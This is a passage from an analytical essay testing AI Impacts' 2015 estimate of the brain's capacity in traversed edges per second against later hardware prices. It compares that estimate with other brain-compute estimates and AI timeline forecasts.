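### What the same capacity costs now

A machine can set a TEPS record because it had a larger budget, even if TEPS have not become cheaper. AI Impacts' growth rate implies that the price should have fallen about 420-fold between May 2015 and November 2025, from $0.26 to $0.0006 per GTEPS-hour. NVIDIA's cluster is a good test of this forecast because its TEPS are probably among the cheapest from any large machine. NVIDIA reported three times the performance per dollar of a comparable machine in the top ten, but it was promoting its own product and gave no prices.

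Each H100 in the record run contributed about 50 GTEPS. At an illustrative rental price of $2 an hour, a GTEPS-hour costs $0.04. A rental price includes the owner's profit, staff and buildings, all of which AI Impacts left out, so using a purchase price is closer to its method. Suppose instead that a buyer pays $30,000 for each H100, including its share of the servers, network and electricity, and uses it for five years.

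| | Forecast for November 2025 | Rented at $2 an hour | Bought for $30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $ per GTEPS-hour | 0.0006 | 0.04 | 0.014 |
| Fall since 2015 | 420-fold | 6-fold | 19-fold |
| Low end of the brain's range, per hour | $11 | $720 | $250 |
| High end of the brain's range, per hour | $390 | $25,600 | $8,800 |

Both H100 prices are assumptions, but the forecast would be on track only if they were far too high. An H100 would have to rent for 3 cents an hour to match the forecast for November 2025. For just the low end of the brain's range to fall to $100 an hour, an H100 would have to rent for 28 cents an hour, or cost about $12,200 including five years of electricity.

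AI Impacts expected hardware matching the low end of its brain estimate to reach $100 an hour in 2022. At the start of that year, Fugaku held the record with 102,956 GTEPS. To meet the forecast, Fugaku and five years of its electricity would have had to cost about $25 million, a tenth of what Livermore paid for Sequoia. That price is unrealistic for a machine with more than 150,000 nodes, so the low-end forecast was too early for large machines.

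The high-end date, 2028 or 2029, has not yet passed, but that forecast also looks very unlikely to come true. The price would have to fall to $0.00016 per GTEPS-hour, or less than a cent an hour for each H100. At 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, that would pay for about 160 watts of electricity, and an H100 at full load draws several times as much. Reaching that price would require much more efficient chips or software.

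The borrowed growth rate is the most likely cause of the forecast's error. According to MEXT's figures, the record for arithmetic rose from 33.8 petaflops on Tianhe-2 in November 2014 to about 1,800 petaflops on El Capitan, an American supercomputer, in November 2025. That is a 54-fold rise, compared with 17-fold for TEPS. These records don't measure price, and different machines hold them, but TEPS did grow more slowly than arithmetic, as Murphy's remark suggested. Even the arithmetic record took more than six years to grow tenfold, so a general slowdown in hardware may also be part of the explanation.

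### Whether better entries would change the result

Few operators tune their machines for Graph500, so the list may understate what current hardware can do. On an earlier list, a cluster of 416 H100 servers at NVIDIA scored 94 GTEPS per server with one program, while 512 H100 servers in the Dallas data centre scored 248 each with another. The record run later reached about 400 per server. At the first cluster's rate, an H100 rented for $2 an hour would provide a GTEPS-hour for $0.17, only slightly less than Sequoia's price in 2015. Most of the sixfold fall in price since then therefore comes from software that few other operators have. A further sevenfold gain would bring the low end to $100 an hour at that rental price. That is possible, but it would be a bigger improvement than NVIDIA's engineers have achieved on this chip so far.

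The largest machines may also be missing from the rankings. The Express Tribune (2026) quoted Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute for Global Conflict and Cooperation as saying that LineShine would not be in the top five for arithmetic if the big cloud companies submitted their systems. Those systems are probably missing from Graph500 too, but this affects the record more than the price per TEPS, because a cluster with ten times as many H100s could score higher but would cost about ten times as much.

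The strongest evidence for the forecast comes from single machines searching small graphs. Graph500's *November 2025 Green* (2025), a ranking by energy efficiency, includes a 64-core machine, Tianhe-HNU, that scored 1,845 GTEPS by itself. Tianhe-2 needed 8,192 nodes to score 2,061. The combined score of ten machines like Tianhe-HNU would match the low end of the brain's range, and a buyer could pay over $400,000 for each and still spend less than $100 an hour over five years. If it were fair to add scores this way, AI Impacts' forecast for the low end would probably have come true.

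But Tianhe-HNU's test graph has only about a billion edges, while the brain has at least 170,000 times as many synapses. The machine has about 3 terabytes of memory. At the 18 bytes per edge that Kogge's figures imply, holding the brain's connections would take more than a thousand such machines, which would have to exchange spikes over a network. AI Impacts chose to measure TEPS because of the burden of such traffic, which a single machine avoids entirely. The prices of large clusters are therefore the better test.

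### Energy per traversed edge

The brain runs on about 20 watts, so AI Impacts' range implies 0.9 to 32 trillion TEPS per watt. The table compares this with Graph500's efficiency figures for November 2025 and with Sequoia's score divided by the power figure AI Impacts used to price it.

| | Billion TEPS per watt | Brain's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 900–32,000 | |
| Tianhe-HNU, graph of 1 billion edges | 22.3 | 40–1,400 times |
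| Best single machine, graph of 17 billion edges | 6.3 | 140–5,100 times |
| TSUBAME4.0, 128 nodes with H100s | 0.0136 | 66,000–2.4 million times |
| Sequoia | 0.003 | 300,000–11 million times |

Tianhe-HNU's TEPS per watt is based on a reported power of 83 watts, which looks low for a 64-core server, since the rated power of its processors alone is several times higher. The figure for TSUBAME4.0, a supercomputer in Yokohama, is also uncertain. Graph500's main list gives its power as 885 kilowatts, more than twice the power given in the efficiency ranking, and using the higher value would halve its TEPS per watt. The true gap is even wider if the machines skip edges, because direction-optimizing search can inflate their scores up to tenfold.

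Electricity has also become a larger part of the price. At TSUBAME4.0's efficiency in the table, matching the low end of the brain's range would take 1.3 megawatts. At 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, that costs $66 an hour, two thirds of the $100 target. NVIDIA's record cluster gets about five times as many TEPS from each H100, so electricity for the same capacity would probably cost closer to $13 an hour.

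## How the estimate compares with others, and how later work used it

In April 2015, a month before AI Impacts published the TEPS estimate, Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, priced hardware to match three older estimates of the brain's capacity, all of which count calculations. Grace assumed that a machine performing 10^15 FLOPS cost $100 an hour in 2015 and that prices fell tenfold every four years.

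### The older estimates

Hans Moravec based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) gives his calculation: a million cells each detect edges or motion ten times a second, and each detection takes 100 calculations, for a total of a billion calculations a second. Moravec multiplied this by 100,000 to get 100 trillion instructions a second for the whole brain. Grace converted that to 3 × 10^13 FLOPS with a formula fitted to real computers. Carlsmith objects that the retina also anticipates motion and adapts to changing light, among other things, so Moravec's starting figure may cover only part of what the retina does.

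Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 10^16 calculations a second, which he thought was enough to reproduce what human intelligence does. Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* cites his earlier calculation, from 1999, which assumed 200 transactions per synapse per second. With 10^14 synapses, that gives 2 × 10^16 transactions a second. AI Impacts also multiplied the number of synapses by a rate, but its rate of 0.1 to 2 spikes a second is 100 to 2,000 times lower than Kurzweil's 200.

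Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated how much computing power it would take to emulate a brain, which means copying the behaviour of its parts in software. Their estimates rise with the level of detail, from 10^18 FLOPS for a network of spiking neurons to 10^22 for a model that includes the electrical behaviour inside each cell and 10^25 for one that adds the cell's chemistry. Participants at their workshop considered these three levels the most plausible.

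| Estimate | Brain's capacity | Price per hour in 2015 | Year the price reaches $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10^13 FLOPS | $3 | 2009 |
| Kurzweil | 10^16 FLOPS | $1,000 | 2019 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking neurons | 10^18 FLOPS | $100,000 | 2027 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical detail | 10^22 FLOPS | $1 billion | 2043 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, chemical detail | 10^25 FLOPS | $1 trillion | 2055 |
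| AI Impacts | 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS | $4,700–$170,000 | 2022–2029 |

When Grace announced the TEPS estimate in May, she wrote that its date was late relative to Moravec's and Kurzweil's, but also that TEPS pointed to the near future "even more strongly" than the estimates taken together. Both statements can be true if the second is about the spread of dates. The older estimates run from 2009 to 2055, while the whole TEPS range falls within seven years.

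However, that narrow range is weak evidence of a near date, because it covers uncertainty about synapse counts and firing rates but not the possibility that TEPS is the wrong measure. AI Impacts noted in 2017 that the range did not represent its uncertainty about the method's reliability. The older estimates differ so widely mainly because they assume different things about what a machine must reproduce, and counting spikes doesn't show which assumption is right.

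### Converting TEPS into FLOPS

To compare its figure directly with estimates in FLOPS, AI Impacts calculated a conversion rate between TEPS and FLOPS. For each of the eight machines with the highest Graph500 scores, it divided the score by the machine's speed in TFLOPS (trillion FLOPS), after adjusting for unused cores. The median was 1.9 GTEPS per TFLOPS and the mean was 1.7. The median corresponds to about 530 floating-point operations per traversed edge.

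AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* applies this rate to the brain:

- Low end: 18,000 GTEPS / 1.9 = 9,500 TFLOPS, or about 10^16 FLOPS
- High end: 640,000 GTEPS / 1.9 = 337,000 TFLOPS, or about 3.4 × 10^17 FLOPS

The page gives the mean as 1.7 but divides by 1.9. Using 1.7 would raise the high end to 3.8 × 10^17, which makes no practical difference. It matters much more whether brains have the same balance of computation and communication as supercomputers, which AI Impacts said it had not investigated.

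The ratio of TEPS to FLOPS in computers has not stayed the same. Fugaku's 2024 score of 204,068 GTEPS, divided by its 442,000 TFLOPS, gives 0.46 GTEPS per TFLOPS. NVIDIA's record cluster got about 50 GTEPS from each H100 chip, which can perform roughly 1,000 TFLOPS at the low numerical precision used in AI training, so its ratio is about 0.05.

| Basis for the exchange rate | GTEPS per TFLOPS | Brain's range in FLOPS |
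|---|---|---|
| Eight leading machines, 2014 | 1.9 | 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 |
| Fugaku, 2024 | 0.46 | 3.9 × 10^16 to 1.4 × 10^18 |
| H100 cluster, 2025, low precision | 0.05 | 3.6 × 10^17 to 1.3 × 10^19 |

With no new information about the brain, the same count of spikes converts to about four times as many FLOPS at Fugaku's rate and nearly forty times as many at the H100's. Part of the jump from Fugaku to the H100 comes from switching to low-precision arithmetic, which chips can do faster than the high-precision arithmetic behind the other two ratios. Neurons don't use floating-point numbers, so a forecaster has no obvious reason to prefer one precision over the other. The converted figure therefore depends on the design of computers at least as much as on the brain.

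### How AI Impacts used the figure

AI Impacts itself made the most substantial use of the estimate, in *Costs of human-level hardware*, which converted the hourly price into a purchase price of $200 million to $7 billion. The page listed this beside the cost of matching the brain's FLOPS ($100,000 to $30 quadrillion) and the cost of storing its information ($300 to $3,000). It warns against adding these costs together, because hardware bought for its TEPS also provides FLOPS.

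AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) used the TEPS estimate to forecast when a machine would perform as many calculations as a brain for the price of a human worker. At $100 an hour, three years of round-the-clock work costs $2.6 million. AI Impacts converted the brain estimate to FLOPS, divided it by this amount, and concluded that hardware must provide 4 to 130 billion FLOPS per dollar. Cheap hardware in 2017 provided 0.3 to 30 billion, so the ranges already overlapped.

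AI Impacts weighted this TEPS-based range at 60 per cent and a much broader set of brain estimates at 40 per cent. It concluded that there was a 30 per cent chance that such hardware already existed, a 45 per cent chance that it would arrive by 2040, and a 25 per cent chance that it would come later. By then it had also found that hardware prices were falling tenfold every 10 to 16 years, rather than every four years as it had assumed in 2015.

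However, converting the estimate to FLOPS defeated the purpose of measuring communication. Ten H100s provide about 10^16 low-precision FLOPS, enough for the low end of the converted range. At the record cluster's rate per GPU, they would reach only 500 GTEPS, 1/36 of the 18,000 GTEPS from which AI Impacts derived that low end. If communication is the bottleneck, a forecast based on the price of FLOPS will be too early.

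### Carlsmith's report and the biological anchors

Joseph Carlsmith wrote his 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, which wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. After consulting more than 30 experts, he concluded that, given the right software, it is more likely than not that 10^15 FLOPS is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain. He listed the TEPS estimate among his main estimates, converted to 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOPS, but he had not checked it and put little weight on it.

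He gave several reasons for caution. The best balance between communication and computation varies by task and has changed over time in computers. Evolution also worked under different constraints than chip designers do. And the brain may have more relevant "edges" than synapses, or more "vertices" than neurons. He still thought estimates based on communication might be useful, and included them mostly to prompt further work.

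Carlsmith's preferred method nevertheless depends on almost the same quantity that AI Impacts estimated. He multiplied 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses each second. AI Impacts' range lies entirely inside this one. Carlsmith then allowed 1 to 100 arithmetic operations per arriving spike and reached 10^13 to 10^17 FLOPS, whereas AI Impacts' exchange rate amounts to about 530 operations per spike. Carlsmith's factor is also uncertain, but he based it on models of what a synapse does to the receiving neuron, while AI Impacts based its rate on the capabilities of supercomputers.

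His report includes a second estimate based on communication, from Paul Christiano, a co-founder of AI Impacts. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano* records the reasoning. Christiano assumed that each neuron fires about once a second and that each spike carries about 10 bits. From the total length of the brain's wiring, he estimated that the brain sends about 10^11 bytes a second over short distances and 10^9 over long ones. The V100, an NVIDIA chip of the time, moves 10^12 bytes a second to and from its memory and 3 × 10^11 to other chips. If all we know is that the chip communicates at least as well as the brain, we should guess that it also computes at least as well. This suggests that the brain needs no more than the V100's 10^14 FLOPS.

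This is at least a hundred times lower than the figure converted from TEPS, although both estimates start from spikes. Most of the gap comes from how they count a spike that reaches many synapses. If 86 billion neurons each send 10 bits a second, the total is about 10^11 bytes a second, the same as Christiano's short-distance figure. This calculation counts each spike once, whereas TEPS counts it at each of the thousands of synapses it reaches. A computer can send a spike to another processor once and distribute it there, so the lower count is reasonable for traffic between processors. The receiving processor must still update every synapse the spike reaches, and the higher count includes that work.

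Christiano's comparison also changes when memory is considered. Carlsmith calculated that storing one byte for each of the brain's synapses would take roughly 3,000 to 30,000 V100s. Together these would perform 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOPS, far more than the single chip in the original comparison.

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague, drew on his analysis in her 2020 forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, Cotra compared the computing needed to train such a system with several biological quantities, or "anchors". These included the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32 and all the computation done by nervous systems over evolutionary history. Epoch AI describes each anchor in floating-point operations, not TEPS. Any influence from AI Impacts'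 estimate would have come through Carlsmith, who gave it little weight.

Using the converted TEPS figure would have changed Cotra's dates only moderately. Cotra assumed that computing prices would halve every two and a half years, that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years, and that spending on the largest projects would double every two years after 2025. Under these assumptions, the effective computing that the largest projects could afford would grow tenfold about every two and a half years. Replacing Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOPS with 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 would therefore delay the lifetime anchor by about two and a half to six and a half years while those trends lasted. The difference between anchors is far larger, with a median requirement of 10^28 operations for the lifetime anchor and 10^41 for the evolutionary one.

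### Press coverage and teaching

The press reported the estimate in the summer of 2015. ScienceAlert's *Your brain is still 30 times more powerful than the best supercomputers* quotes Grace telling *IEEE Spectrum* that a practical benefit of measuring communication was that "it hadn't been done before". The article correctly says that the brain might be anywhere from equal to Sequoia to 30 times faster, but its headline gives only the top of the range, as does Fossbytes' headline, *Your Brain Is 30 Times Faster Than The Best Supercomputers*. ScienceAlert also told readers that they could earn $4,700 to $170,000 by renting out their brain's computing power. Those figures were the price of a supercomputer with the brain's estimated TEPS, and a brain can't run a supercomputer's programs.

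In *Human Brain Performance Compared To Supercomputers* (2017), the psychiatrist George Dawson says he had been using TEPS in neurobiology lectures for about a year to give a rough idea of the brain's computing power. In the 1990s he had tried to calculate the brain's bandwidth, beginning with the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins its two halves. He multiplied 200 million fibres by 300 bits a second and got 60 billion bits a second, but he couldn't extend the calculation because he lacked fibre counts for about eleven other tracts. AI Impacts' method gave him a figure for the whole brain without those counts.

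Dawson's old calculation also shows how uncertain a count in bits can be. Christiano assumed that the same bundle has 100 million fibres, each carrying 10 bits a second. That makes a billion bits a second, a sixtieth of Dawson's total. AI Impacts chose TEPS as its unit on the assumption that communication limits the brain as it limits computers. The resulting figures can't confirm that assumption, though Dawson said that they illustrate it if they are accurate.

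### Whether TEPS suits modern AI

According to AI Impacts, neural networks in 2015 typically ran on single machines because communication between processors took so many resources. It thought it quite plausible that communication would become a very large bottleneck as the networks grew. This concern is more relevant now that companies train their largest models on many thousands of chips.

Companies usually share the work by giving each group of chips a copy of the model and part of the training data. Each group calculates changes to the model's parameters, and the groups average their changes before the next step. If a company doubles the number of groups but processes the same amount of data per step, each group has half as much arithmetic to do but still has to exchange changes for the whole model. Beyond some point, extra chips spend most of their time waiting. Companies can process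 more data per step to keep the chips busy, but this eventually brings smaller gains in learning.

Moving data can also slow down a single chip. A V100 can perform about 100 operations in the time it takes to move one byte to or from memory. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers takes about two billion operations. At two bytes per number, the two tables and the result fill 6 million bytes, so the chip performs over 300 operations per byte and is limited by its arithmetic speed. But when a language model generates a reply for one user, the chip multiplies each table by a single column of numbers. That takes about one operation per byte, so the chip runs at around 1 per cent of its full speed. Serving a hundred users at once helps, because the chip can use each number it fetches a hundred times.

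All this supports measuring communication, but not in TEPS. A graph search accesses memory in an unpredictable order, whereas a neural network reads its tables in a known order, and its chips exchange large blocks of numbers at predictable times. A machine could be excellent at running neural networks and mediocre at Graph500. Bytes per second, the unit Christiano used, is therefore a better guide to how well a machine runs today's AI. TEPS is more relevant to simulating a brain, where small messages go to irregular destinations.

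Some researchers still argue about the brain's FLOPS. In 2015 Tim Dettmers estimated that running the brain's algorithms would take at least 10^21 FLOPS, and concluded that a technological singularity was unlikely this century. *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near* disputes this figure, and in December 2025 its author added a note saying they were more confident than ever in that part of the argument.

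Many forecasters, however, now extrapolate from what AI systems can do. In March 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that the length of software tasks that models could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It measured length by how long the tasks take skilled people. *AI 2027*, a scenario published the following month, used that trend to estimate when AI would outperform the best human programmers. This method requires a judgement about how long a task must be before completing it counts as human-level work, but not an estimate of the brain's capacity.
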